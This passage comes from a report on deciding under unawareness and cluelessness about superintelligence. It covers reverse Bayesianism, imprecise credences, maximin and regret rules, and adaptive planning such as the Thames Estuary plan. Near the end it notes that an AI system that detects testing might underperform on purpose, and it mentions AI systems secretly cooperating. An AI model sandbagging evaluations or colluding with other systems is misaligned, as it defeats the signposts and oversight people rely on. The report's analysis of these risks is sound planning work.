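Steele and Stefánsson argue that keeping the ratios fixed is sometimes wrong. In one example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house after she said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are probably having an affair and aren't just warm friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he hadn't considered. A party would innocently explain what he saw, so he should now think an affair less likely *relative* to a warm friendship, which reverse Bayesianism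 forbids. Special relativity similarly changed physicists' relative confidence in older claims about the speed of light.

A defender could divide the man's change of mind into two steps. The man first adds the party to the possibilities he considers, keeping the ratios between his old probabilities, and then revises those ratios in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be unexplained, because he receives no further evidence after the first.

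Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives a pair of cases that together raise a further problem for keeping the ratios between existing credences fixed. In one, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and assigns credence 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant the guest knows of, the credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then the guest realizes that there might be another tenant. If the credences in "Bob" and "a tenant" must keep the same ratio, they stay equal, and the other tenant gets zero. The sensible response is to keep the landlord and Bob equal, for example at 0.4 each, and give 0.2 to the other tenant. The credence that the singer is a tenant then rises to 0.6.

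In the other case, someone tossing a fair coin believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so they assign 0.5 each to heads and the lion. They then learn that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. Treating this case like the shower would give heads 0.4, the lion 0.4 and Stonehenge 0.2. Tails would then have a probability of 0.6, which is wrong for a fair coin. Heads should stay at 0.5, and the lion and Stonehenge should share the other 0.5.

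The two cases have the same logical form but different correct answers, so Mahtani concludes that no purely formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism can get both right. The answers differ because of what people know about flats and coins.

This matters for forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose a planner assigns a 10 per cent probability to losing control of AI and knows of only one way it could happen. When she learns of a second way, she has to decide whether to raise the total or divide the 10 per cent between the two. If she reached that figure by studying the first route in detail, the case is like the shower, and the total should probably rise. If she reached it by a general judgment about how hard AI is to control, the case is more like the coin, and the two routes should probably share the 10 per cent. People who publish a single figure seldom say which method they used.

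Mahtani's own explanation is that people often have attitudes toward possibilities they haven't consciously considered. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared housing would be only mildly surprised to hear a second tenant shout from the shower, while an old friend of the tenant who had often stayed in the same small flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, but the possibility was more remote for the friend. She doesn't claim that this explanation covers radically new concepts or transformative experiences, and a singularity could involve many of both.

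Other researchers have tried to repair the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that one needs a theory of how a person's set of possibilities changes before one can give a rule for extending credences to the new set. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some old possibilities as well as add new ones. In a preliminary note, Schipper (2025) considers someone who isn't completely confident in their original credences. A new possibility may then lead them to replace those credences entirely with others they had held in reserve.

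Keeping the ratios fixed still seems a reasonable default when the new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare. If the planner's fourth scenario is a volcanic eruption that interrupts AI development, she has little reason to change the relative probabilities of the other three. If it involves AI systems secretly cooperating with one another, any scenario that relies on one system to supervise another should lose proportionally more probability than the rest.

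### Putting a value on the unknown

In Karni and Vierø's original model, people adjust to each discovery and then act as if their list of possible outcomes were complete. In the later *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014), people expect further surprises. Each person has a credence that something unlisted will happen and a *utility of the unknown*, a number that represents how much they fear or welcome it.

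One could measure a person's credence in an unlisted outcome by offering her bets. Suppose she would win a prize if an outcome not on her list occurred, and she considers this bet as good as a lottery ticket with a 10 per cent chance of the same prize. Her credence in an unlisted outcome is then 0.1. She doesn't have to know what that outcome would be, as long as everyone can tell afterwards whether one occurred.

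A discovery can raise or lower this credence. Explorers who mapped a new region of the Earth left fewer regions to find, but the discoveries of atoms and of the structure of DNA answered some questions while showing scientists how much else they didn't know. Earman's catch-all only loses credence as new theories appear, whereas a planner who learns more about advanced AI may reasonably raise her credence in outcomes she hasn't listed.

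Karni and Vierø illustrate the utility of the unknown with two medicines for the same condition. Doctors have prescribed one for years, while the other is new, did better in trials, and may have side effects that nobody has foreseen. As an invented example, suppose success is worth 10 and failure 0. The old medicine succeeds 60 per cent of the time and otherwise fails, so its expected utility is 6. The new one succeeds 70 per cent of the time, fails 20 per cent of the time, and has an unlisted effect the remaining 10 per cent. If *u* is the utility of the unknown, the new medicine's expected utility is 7 + 0.1*u*, so it is the better choice whenever *u* is greater than −10.

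A patient who takes the old medicine therefore behaves as if *u* were below −10. Under this model, fear of the unknown can be part of a consistent set of preferences. But *u* is inferred from the patient's choices, so a patient who hasn't yet decided can't use the model to work out how much fear is reasonable. The model also uses the same *u* for every unlisted effect, whether it turns out to be a mild rash or a fatal stroke.

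### A decision with an unlisted part

A government is choosing between two ways of preparing for superintelligence, A and B. Its advisers have listed all the outcomes they can think of and give the whole list a probability of 0.7. Averaged over the listed outcomes, A has a value of 10 and B a value of 6. The catch-all gets the remaining 0.3. Let *d* be the value of A minus the value of B, averaged over whatever the catch-all contains. The difference in expected utility is

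EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.7 × (10 − 6) + 0.3 × d = 2.8 + 0.3d

A is better whenever this is above zero, that is, whenever *d* is greater than about −9.3. The government only needs to judge whether B would do better than A in the unlisted outcomes by more than 9.3 on average, which is more than twice A's advantage on the list. It doesn't need to know what those outcomes are, or how good either act would be in them.

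The 0.3 is uncertain, so the table shows how the threshold changes if the catch-all is larger or smaller while the averages stay at 10 and 6.

| Probability of the catch-all | A is better if *d* is greater than |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −36 |
| 0.3 | −9.3 |
| 0.5 | −4 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 |

A rough idea of both numbers may therefore be enough. If the advisers are sure that the catch-all's probability is at most 0.5 and that *d* is at least −3, they should choose A. But if the catch-all's probability is 0.9, almost any disadvantage of A in the unlisted outcomes outweighs its advantage in the listed ones.

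Discovering a single outcome can also change the calculation a great deal. Suppose the advisers think of a new outcome in which A has a value of −20 and B a value of 5, and give it a probability of 0.1, taken from the catch-all. The new outcome contributes 0.1 × (−25), or −2.5, which reduces A's lead from 2.8 to 0.3. The catch-all now has a probability of 0.2, so A is better only if *d* for the remaining unlisted outcomes is greater than −1.5.

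None of the theories in this section gives the advisers a value for *d*. At best, they could use a Good–Turing estimate for the probability of the catch-all. Reverse Bayesianism is a rule for adjusting the credences of the listed outcomes, so it may change the 10 and the 6. With open-minded Bayesianism, the advisers can conclude that A is better by 4 if one of the listed outcomes happens, but they can't conclude anything about what to do if none does. Karni and Vierø's utility of the unknown would have to come from the advisers' own preferences between acts like A and B, and those preferences are what they are trying to work out.

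Karni and Vierø's 2013 article contains a real case in which *d* was strongly negative. While France was trying to build the Panama Canal, French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants from crawling up. The bowls were an improvement, judged by the outcomes the doctors had in mind. But the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the water, and the doctors didn't know that mosquitoes spread the disease and couldn't have learned it from any rule for adjusting credences.

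They might still have learned that *d* was negative without discovering why. If they had put bowls in only some hospitals, they could have noticed more fever there years before anyone understood the role of mosquitoes. People can evaluate some AI policies this way while the systems are still weak. Planners cannot make such a comparison for the singularity itself, and they may want to set *d* to zero because they see no reason to favor either act. They would need to defend that assumption separately.

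## Whether unforeseeable consequences make every choice arbitrary

A government that sets *d* to zero assumes that the effects it hasn't thought of make neither act better on average. People make the same assumption whenever they judge an act only by the effects they can foresee. Several philosophers argue that this assumption is often unjustified and that people are therefore *clueless*, meaning that they can only judge arbitrarily which of two acts has the better total consequences. If that is true of everything a government could do about superintelligence, nobody can show that preparing is better than doing nothing, even if parts of the post-singularity world are predictable.

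### Effects that don't fade

Max Tremmel, a priest in the German city of Passau, said that his predecessor at the cathedral had, as a boy, saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Mogensen retells the story in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) to show that an act with good immediate effects can have terrible later ones.

James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) argues that acts normally have enormous unforeseen effects. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, his argument starts from acts that affect which people will exist. Many of the most important acts do this directly, and a very large number of trivial ones help to cause acts that do. Nobody can trace the results, which are far larger than the foreseeable consequences. Lenman concluded that consequences can't guide action, and he used this to argue against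 consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across a road. The help slightly changes the timing of both people's journeys home, which delays or speeds up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does is partly a result of the help.

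Such effects probably don't cancel out. Suppose helping makes a million unforeseen differences to the world, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 and independent of the rest. Their total has an average of zero, but its standard deviation is the square root of a million, or 1,000. If the foreseeable benefit of helping is 10, helping has only about a 50.4 per cent chance of turning out better overall.

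### Simple cluelessness

The *expected* value of helping in this example is still 10, because the unforeseen differences average to zero. Greaves calls such cases simple and thinks this is the right way to treat them. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. Someone who gives the two stories equal credence can ignore both when choosing.

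Lenman would object that this relies on the principle of indifference, which requires equal credences in possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. The principle leads to contradictions if people apply it to everything. Suppose we know nothing about the color of a book. The principle gives red a credence of one half if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if we divide them into ten colors.

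Greaves answers that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Doctors rely on some version of the principle when they interpret medical trials, and so does anyone who gives heads a credence of one half before tossing an unfamiliar coin. Nobody has stated exactly when the principle applies, but the matching stories about the old lady look like a clear case where it does.

Other critics have defended consequentialism against Lenman. Joanna Burch-Brown, in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the results of a single act. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to general scepticism about knowledge, which doesn't show that there is no external world. The forum post *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*,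 named after Lenman's paper, separates what matters from whether anyone can track it. These last two replies may save consequentialism as a theory, but they don't help anyone decide what to do.

### Complex cluelessness

Greaves thinks cases of *complex* cluelessness are harder. In these cases, a person has some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects would tend to be substantially better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

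Greaves's main example is donating money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or reduce it by leading parents to have fewer children. A larger population may strain the environment or produce more inventions. Foreign funding may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. Unlike the stories about the dictator, these arguments aren't mirror images, and Greaves sees no plausible principle that requires equal credence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

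A pause in training the most capable AI systems is a similar case. It would give safety researchers more time, but it might also let less careful developers catch up. Evidence about how quickly safety research advances has little in common with evidence about which developers would obey a pause, so we cannot assume by symmetry that the two effects cancel out.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases, and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. The boundary is hard to draw. Even the old lady's case starts to look complex once somebody considers that helping people across the road in public may encourage others to do the same, but may also make the town slower to build a safe crossing.

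### Choosing with more than one credence

Greaves and Mogensen both explore the idea that a person in a complex case should have an *imprecise credence*, a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The set contains every function that the evidence doesn't count against more than the others. These are the *admissible* credences. The person then needs a new rule for choosing, and Mogensen defends the *maximality rule* as one that nobody can yet rule out:

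A is better than B if and only if EU_p(A) > EU_p(B) for every admissible p

EU_p(A) is the expected utility of A calculated with the probability function *p*. An act is permissible if no available alternative is better in this sense.

Suppose a pause is worth 60 if it helps and −40 if it backfires, compared with carrying on. The evidence allows a credence of either 0.7 or 0.3 that it will help.

| Credence that a pause helps | Expected value of pausing | Expected value of carrying on | Better act |
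|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 40 = 30 | 0 | Pausing |
| 0.3 | 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 40 = −10 | 0 | Carrying on |

The credences rank the acts differently, so under the maximality rule neither act is better. But the acts aren't equally good either, because then any small advantage would make one better. Suppose a pause also saved some electricity, worth 5 whatever else happened. Its expected values would rise to 35 and −5, and neither act would be better even then. An imprecise credence doesn't always leave the choice undecided. If the admissible credences ran from 0.5 to 0.7, pausing would be worth between 10 and 30, and it would be the better act.

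Since both acts are permissible under this rule, a person could pick either one. Greaves doubts that this captures what is troubling about complex cases, because people pick happily between two equally good options but feel uneasy about the bed nets. A stricter rule would permit an act only if no admissible credence favored another, so it would forbid both pausing and carrying on. Greaves finds it more promising to say that in such cases there is no definite fact about which act is permissible.

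Mogensen applies the maximality rule to a choice that most people find easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a critically ill child's wish. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2018 that bed nets save a young child's life for about $4,500. But nets also affect population, the environment and the pace of invention, and these very slightly change the risk of human extinction. If the value of the future is the total value of all the lives in it, even a very slight change in that risk matters more than the child's life. Bostrom estimated that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Mogensen suggests that some admissible credence therefore favors granting the wish, so an impartial donor doesn't have to prefer the nets.

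Mogensen admits that he can't prove that the admissible credences are so spread out, because nobody has a good theory of which ones the evidence allows. One proposal is that a person's credences should cover every objective chance that the evidence leaves open, but this gives the wrong answer when someone draws a coin at random from a bag containing two, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time. The chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, yet the right credence is exactly one half. He relies instead on intuition, and says he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities even though he can't find a decision theory that supports them.

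### Consequences nobody has thought of

Greaves and Mogensen mostly discuss considerations that people can name. In his 2025 sequence of four posts, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, Anthony DiGiovanni adds considerations that nobody has named. He addresses impartial altruists, people who want to do what is best for all sentient beings, wherever and whenever they live. He concludes that impartial altruism gives them no non-arbitrary reason to prefer any act to any other.

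A later summary, DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness*, divides the argument into three premises. Roughly, they are:

1. To justify preferring A to B, an impartial altruist needs grounds to expect that an idealized version of themselves, who had thought everything through, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If their understanding of the two acts' consequences is too coarse, they have no such grounds.
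3. Because of unawareness, their understanding is that coarse for every pair of acts.

In the third post of the sequence, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he uses a range called *unawareness-inclusive expected value*. He thinks nothing in the evidence would make one number in the range the right one, so the range doesn't represent uncertainty about a true value inside it. In the earlier decision between A and B, A led by 2.8 + 0.3*d*. If *d* could reasonably be anything from −20 to 20, A's lead runs from −3.2 to 8.8, so the choice is undecided.

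He supports the third premise by arguing that people know very little about what determines large-scale consequences, such as how a civilization would develop after superintelligence. He adds that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of whether something was beneficial, so they should expect to discover more.

Critics reply that unawareness affects every decision. Nobody can list all the ways eating a sandwich could go wrong, but people still eat lunch. DiGiovanni answers that we understand sandwiches well, have eaten many of them, and care mostly about the next few hours, so our unawareness is too small to change the decision. The distinction is reasonable, but it is one of degree, and he has no precise way to say how much unawareness is too much. Securing a laboratory's computers against theft, for example, is an intermediate case between eating lunch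 and trying to influence the fate of the galaxy.

### Acting on a best guess

The simplest reply is to reject imprecise credences. In standard Bayesian theory, a rational person has a single credence for every claim, even if only a guess, and can therefore compare any two acts. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) treats a complex case as one in which a person's credence is fragile, meaning that a little more evidence or thought could easily move it. A fragile credence of 0.55 that a pause would help still favors pausing in the earlier example, where any credence above 0.4 does.

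The philosopher Adam Elga argues that imprecise credences lead to foolish choices. Suppose someone's credence that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. They can take a bet that wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and then another with the payoffs reversed. Each bet has an expected value between −$5 and $10, so the maximality rule lets them refuse each one. But taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Mogensen accepts this as a drawback of the rule. However, it seems to be a reason to judge such bets together rather than to have precise credences, because taking both is better than refusing both under every admissible credence.

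DiGiovanni's main answer is that a precise number would be arbitrary, not just hard to find. He accepts that good forecasters beat chance with precise probabilities in geopolitics, but he doesn't think this shows that anyone can weigh the effects of an AI regulation on the whole future. He also points out that careful people's estimates of the risk from AI still differ by orders of magnitude after long debate.

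The reply helps less than it appears to. If rationality merely permits a precise credence, two ministers with the same evidence may settle on 0.7 and 0.3. Each can act consistently, but neither can tell the other why pausing is right or wrong. If rationality requires a particular credence, somebody has to identify and justify it, and nobody has a method for doing so in complex cases. Still, ministers have to act, and a best guess at least keeps their decisions consistent and open to correction.

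### Symmetry again

Another reply is that Greaves's treatment of simple cases also covers consequences nobody has imagined. We have no idea whether these consequences are good or bad, so they should contribute zero to expected value, as in the example of the old lady.

DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* argues that not knowing which direction the unknown consequences point is different from knowing that they balance. Learning of a new possible consequence should also change what people believe about those they haven't discovered, which breaks the symmetry between good and bad unknowns. For example, a regulator might learn that publishing a safety test lets developers train systems to pass it without becoming safer. She should then suspect that publishing tests backfires in other ways. But she may also have learned that earlier published tests had unexpected benefits, and there is no common scale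 for weighing the two discoveries.

DiGiovanni illustrates the difference with an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Suppose someone has no idea whether a pause would reduce the risk, and treats the number of signatures as weak evidence that it would. The number then rises from 34,000 to 40,000. If the earlier evidence had balanced exactly, this person should now favor a pause. DiGiovanni finds that implausible, since such weak evidence should still leave the person with no idea. Defenders of precise credences accept that the person should now favor a pause. They say the person has learned something, though further thought might easily outweigh it.

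Symmetry therefore seems to let a planner ignore effects about which she has no evidence at all, such as hurricanes caused by a wave of the hand. But it doesn't justify setting *d* to zero when she has evidence on both sides about what kinds of surprise an act tends to cause.

### Giving more weight to some credences

Under the maximality rule, a single admissible credence can block a verdict that all the others support. If an act's expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from −0.001 to 1,000 across these credences, the rule leaves the choice undecided. If a little new evidence then raises the lower end to +0.001, the rule ranks the act above doing nothing, although almost nothing has changed. Critics conclude that one act can be better justified than another to some degree without being better under every credence.

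One simple rule of this kind compares the midpoints of the two ranges. It favors the act in the last example but has odd results of its own. The table shows the expected values of two acts under three admissible credences, first alone and then combined with an unrelated event that will happen whichever act someone chooses.

| | Credence 1 | Credence 2 | Credence 3 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
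| A | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A plus the unrelated event | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B plus the unrelated event | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

A has the higher midpoint without the event and B has the higher midpoint with it, although the event adds the same amount to both. Taking the midpoint of the *difference* between two acts avoids this problem but can rank acts in a cycle. If A's lead over B is 3, −2 or −2 under the three credences, and B's lead over C is −2, 3 or −2, then A's lead over C is 1, 1 or −4. The midpoints of these leads are 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

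These flaws don't justify the maximality rule, which still looks too strict when nearly all the evidence points one way. A better graded rule may exist. But DiGiovanni's more basic answer is that the ends of the range are themselves too vague to compare. In the pause example, the numbers 30 and −10 make pausing look better supported. For a real pause, we would need a reason to think the best case outweighs the worst, which is the kind of judgment in dispute.

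### Aims that most views share

A planner could also pursue an intermediate aim, such as avoiding human extinction, instead of trying to estimate total consequences. People who disagree about nearly everything else mostly agree that extinction would be bad.

Mogensen doubts that this helps an impartial donor, because there is little good evidence that work aimed at the distant future achieves its ultimate goals, and nobody will be able to observe the results. People can agree that extinction is bad without knowing whether a particular treaty would make it less likely.

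DiGiovanni adds that achieving the aim may not increase total value. Whether human survival is good for all sentient beings depends on what the survivors do, including how they treat animals and any digital minds they create. An act that reduces the risk of extinction will also have other effects, for example on who controls the first superintelligence, and these may matter more. This objection has less force for someone who values human survival for its own sake. That person needs to judge only whether the treaty works, which is still difficult but much easier than judging all its effects.

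### Reasons that don't depend on total consequences

DiGiovanni accepts that his view leaves it undecided, from the standpoint of impartial welfare alone, whether torturing one's family is worse than leaving them unharmed, because the distant effects of either act might outweigh the immediate ones. He still holds that conscience and other moral norms forbid torture. Many critics take the implication about welfare as a sign that the argument is flawed.

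People have reasons to act that don't depend on knowing all the consequences. Parents have special duties to their children, companies should keep their promises, and governments owe their citizens protection. A government can prepare for superintelligence because its citizens might die, without claiming to know that their survival is best for the universe.

This works only if such reasons are separate from impartial value. If someone adds them to the same total, as an extra 5 for pausing, the total still ranges from −5 to 35. Even if the reasons are separate, the government needs forecasts. If superintelligence arrives within a few decades, what happens to people alive today may depend on the same unfamiliar mechanisms that make the distant future hard to predict. The duty to protect citizens gives the government a definite aim, but the government still has to find a measure that achieves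 it.

### Preparing and doing nothing

If DiGiovanni's argument succeeds, impartial altruists have no reason to prefer preparing for a singularity to not preparing. The argument for futility reaches a similar conclusion, but DiGiovanni's is harder to refute because it requires only weak unpredictability and a demanding standard for calling one act better, whereas the argument for futility required strong unpredictability. The defense of preparation at the start of this report assumed that preparing would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 to 10 percentage points. He would say that an honest range covering all the consequences always includes values below zero.

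The word "always" is the least secure part of the argument. Nobody has a theory of which credences are admissible, so nobody can show that the range extends below zero for every possible measure. It may well do so for a worldwide pause, which has serious arguments on both sides. The arguments against fixing a known flaw in the software that confines an AI system under test are much weaker, and mostly concern remote effects for which opposite effects are just as easy to imagine. A critic could fairly treat that case as simple. DiGiovanni would probably reply that the fix's effects on the distant future are still too poorly understood to compare.

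The argument also applies to doing nothing, because the consequences of doing nothing extend indefinitely into the future too. In the pause example, carrying on scored zero only because the table measured pausing against it. Measured against pausing, carrying on is worth between −30 and 10, so its advocates can't claim that it is the better act either. A government can't avoid arbitrary choices by leaving AI development to others, because it could have changed the effects of their decisions.

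## Plans that do not depend on a forecast

Some decision rules compare plans scenario by scenario without using probabilities, so a government can follow one even if its advisers never agree on how likely each scenario is. Such a rule also avoids the problem of cluelessness about total consequences, because it compares plans only in the scenarios somebody has listed. Adding a scenario can therefore change the choice of plan.

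### Choosing by the worst result

Suppose a government can prepare for superintelligence either by funding many independent research teams (Act A) or by creating a central authority that can shut down every large AI system (Act B). Its advisers think of three scenarios and estimate how good each act would be in each one. Later they think of a fourth, in which a political faction tries to seize power and captures the shutdown authority if it exists.

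| Scenario | Value of A | Value of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Sudden takeoff | −10 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| AI progress stalls | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Attempted coup (added later) | 5 | −15 | 0 | 20 |

The *maximin* rule picks the act whose worst result is best. In the original three scenarios, A's worst result is −10 and B's is 2, so the rule picks B. The *minimax regret* rule uses the last two columns. An act's regret in a scenario is how far its result falls short of the best result available there. The rule picks the act with the smallest maximum regret, which is again B, with 4 compared with 12 for A.

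When the advisers add the attempted coup, B's worst result falls to −15 and its maximum regret rises to 20, so A is now the best option under both rules. Maximin switches to A whenever somebody adds a scenario in which B scores below −10 and worse than A. Minimax regret switches to A whenever somebody adds one in which A beats B by more than 12.

The new scenario has this effect however unlikely it is. In the earlier calculation with a catch-all, the advisers weighted the unlisted outcomes by their probability, so a remote possibility counted for little. Here a coup with one chance in a billion counts as much as one with an even chance. The advisers therefore have to make a rough judgment of probability when they decide which scenarios are plausible enough to list.

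Maximin also depends only on each act's worst case. If A were worth a million in a gradual takeoff, maximin would still select B from the original list. Minimax regret would then favor A, but under that rule an option the government rejects can change its choice between the other two. Suppose a third act, removing all restrictions on AI companies, is worth 20, −20 and 0 in the original three scenarios. Its maximum regret is 22, so the government rejects it. But adding it to the list raises the best available result in a gradual takeoff from 10 to 20. B's maximum regret rises to 14 while A's stays at 12, so the government switches from B to A.

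### Good enough in most scenarios

Long-term planners often prefer a rule called *robust satisficing*. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then looking for the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

Whether A or B wins depends on what counts as "good enough", which the rule doesn't determine. If zero or above is good enough, B passes in all three original scenarios and A in two, so B wins. If the bar is 3, A passes in two scenarios and B in one, so A wins.

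Another problem with counting scenarios is that the result depends on how they are divided. With the bar at zero and the coup on the list, each act passes in three scenarios out of four. If an adviser splits the sudden takeoff into two scenarios, one that starts in a company and one that starts in a military laboratory, each with the same values as the original, B passes in four out of five and A in three out of five. B now wins, although nobody has learned anything about the world.

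Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) suspect in *Tough enough?* that this kind of counting implicitly brings probabilities back, since it works much like giving every scenario the same chance. They suggest a defense for people who test plans against a set of admissible credences instead of a set of scenarios. If the evidence supports only the set as a whole, no single credence in it is the correct one, so the share of the set that favors a plan isn't a probability. They concede that this defense doesn't work for scenarios, because exactly one complete description of the future will come true.

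They also explain why planners should count the cases where a plan is good enough rather than those where it is best. Their argument treats each credence as a voter. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer the tax alone. If somebody splits the combined policy into two similar versions, each may get 30 per cent, and the tax wins. If voters can instead approve of every policy they find acceptable, most supporters of one combined version will also approve of the other, so the split does no harm. This matters for planning because anyone can divide a policy into any number of versions.

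The advantage holds only if "good enough" means the same thing whatever other options are available. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the common practice of defining it by regret, which is how much better the best available act would have done. They add that if the Earth became uninhabitable, people would call that a catastrophe even if they discovered that nothing could have prevented it. Regret in that case would be zero.

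### Searching for the ways a plan fails

These rules compare finished plans, but planners can often improve a plan once they know where it fails. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) of RAND, an American research organization, developed a method for this called *robust decision making*. It is designed for *deep uncertainty*, in which the people concerned don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes.

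The planners first list their possible actions, the factors they can't control, the relationships between these, and the measures they will use to judge success. A computer then runs each plan through hundreds or even millions of combinations. The planners look for combinations in which the plan does badly, revise it, and repeat.

Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and pollution in the 21st century, using a simple model that divides the world into a rich North and a poor South. None of the fixed policies they tried did well across the range of futures. They then tested a plan called No Increase, which looked robust at first. It required each region to cut pollution per unit of output at least as fast as its economy grew.

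They then had the computer search for the plan's worst case, starting from 500 random points. In the worst future it found, cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past. Policymakers kept to the target anyway, and the southern economy collapsed. The researchers then wrote a new plan, Safety Valve, to address this. It had the same target but relaxed it if the annual cost went above 1 per cent of output.

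Safety Valve also had a worst case, a future in which pollution rose unchecked, people were very vulnerable to it, and epidemics devastated the population. Even the best plan available gave a dismal result in that future. The computer then tested Safety Valve in 2,278 futures and found high regret in 51 of them, about 2 per cent.

Only at this point did the researchers ask about probability. They calculated that policymakers should keep Safety Valve unless they thought each of the 51 bad futures nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. At exactly ten times, the 51 would have a combined probability of

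(51 × 10) / (51 × 10 + 2,227) ≈ 19 per cent

So the policymakers only have to judge whether the chance of a fairly specific kind of failure is above or below roughly one in five, rather than forecast every uncertain factor. They may still disagree about that one probability, but by then they will have improved the plan as much as they can.

Lempert and colleagues also asked RAND experts to invent surprises that might defeat the plan. The experts proposed a sudden technological advance, a global epidemic, and future generations who live in a virtual world and care about nothing familiar to us. None of these defeated Safety Valve, although the technological advance cut the required odds from about ten to about five. The researchers admitted that with more time or a richer model, the experts could probably have found a surprise that defeated it.

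A plan that survives many listed scenarios may still fail in unlisted ones. Training the Go programs described earlier against known attacks, for example, didn't stop new variations from working. Mogensen and Thorstad mention a version of the argument that a plan which survives the listed scenarios will also survive unlisted ones, but they aren't sure they accept it. A plan that does well because it relies on few assumptions may work better in unforeseen scenarios than one patched against each scenario in turn.

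For a singularity, the main difficulty is building the model. A computer can search millions of combinations, but only of things that somebody has put in the model. To include a superintelligence, the modelers would have to write down what it might do. They could still learn, for example, how quickly a shutdown plan must work at different rates of AI progress, but they couldn't test that plan against a trick none of them had thought of.

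### Preparing to change course

Safety Valve did better than No Increase partly because it adjusted to what happened. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how to build such adjustments into a plan from the start. Planners work out each action's *tipping point*, the conditions under which it would stop meeting its goals. The date when those conditions arrive, the action's *sell-by date*, varies between scenarios. It doesn't have to be exact, since knowing that a flood wall will be high enough for 40 to 60 years may be enough to plan its replacement.

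The planners then choose *signposts*, the information to track, and *triggers*, the values at which they begin a prepared action. In one example, the present policy starts to miss its target after four years. One replacement would last only about five more years. Another would last a century in every scenario except one, so planners could adopt it now, watch for signs of that scenario, and switch if they appeared.

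England's Environment Agency manages flooding in London and the Thames Estuary this way, under a plan first published in 2012. According to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, it checks population, wildlife habitat, the state of the flood defenses and other indicators every five years, and updates the plan every ten. It also follows new sea level projections.

According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*, the ten-year check found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over recent decades and that climate change was wearing out the defenses faster. The agency then set earlier deadlines, which its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records. By 2050, 15 years earlier than before, it must adapt the defenses upstream of the Thames Barrier, the movable barrier that protects London from storm surges. It must decide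 by 2040, instead of 2050, how to replace the barrier. All the options for replacing it remain open.

This shows that an agency can notice change and revise a plan before an emergency, but not that London is better off than it would have been under a fixed plan with generous margins. Watching one plan over time can't prove that a planning method works unless somebody carries out a rival plan alongside it, a general difficulty that Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge.

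The Thames planners also have a lot of time. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* sets 2070 as the date for having the replacement in place, 30 years after the decision. Sea level rises slowly enough to make that possible. AI may not give anyone so much warning. Suppose a government sets a trigger some number of doublings before the level of AI capability it considers dangerous. In the worst case, the capability passes the trigger just after a test and nobody notices until the next one:

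warning = (doublings between trigger and danger × doubling time) − time between tests

With three doublings of four months each and a test every three months, the government gets at least nine months' warning, so a response that takes six months would be ready in time. If the doubling time falls to two months, the warning may be only three months, and the same response would come too late. The government could set the trigger earlier, but would then have more false alarms.

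Signposts for AI have two further problems that signposts for sea level don't. An AI system that can tell when people are testing it might do badly on purpose, so the signpost could fail when it is most needed. The people who set a trigger may also have a reason to move it. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a system reaches a named capability, but a company can change its own thresholds when complying with them becomes expensive.

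### Scenarios for a singularity

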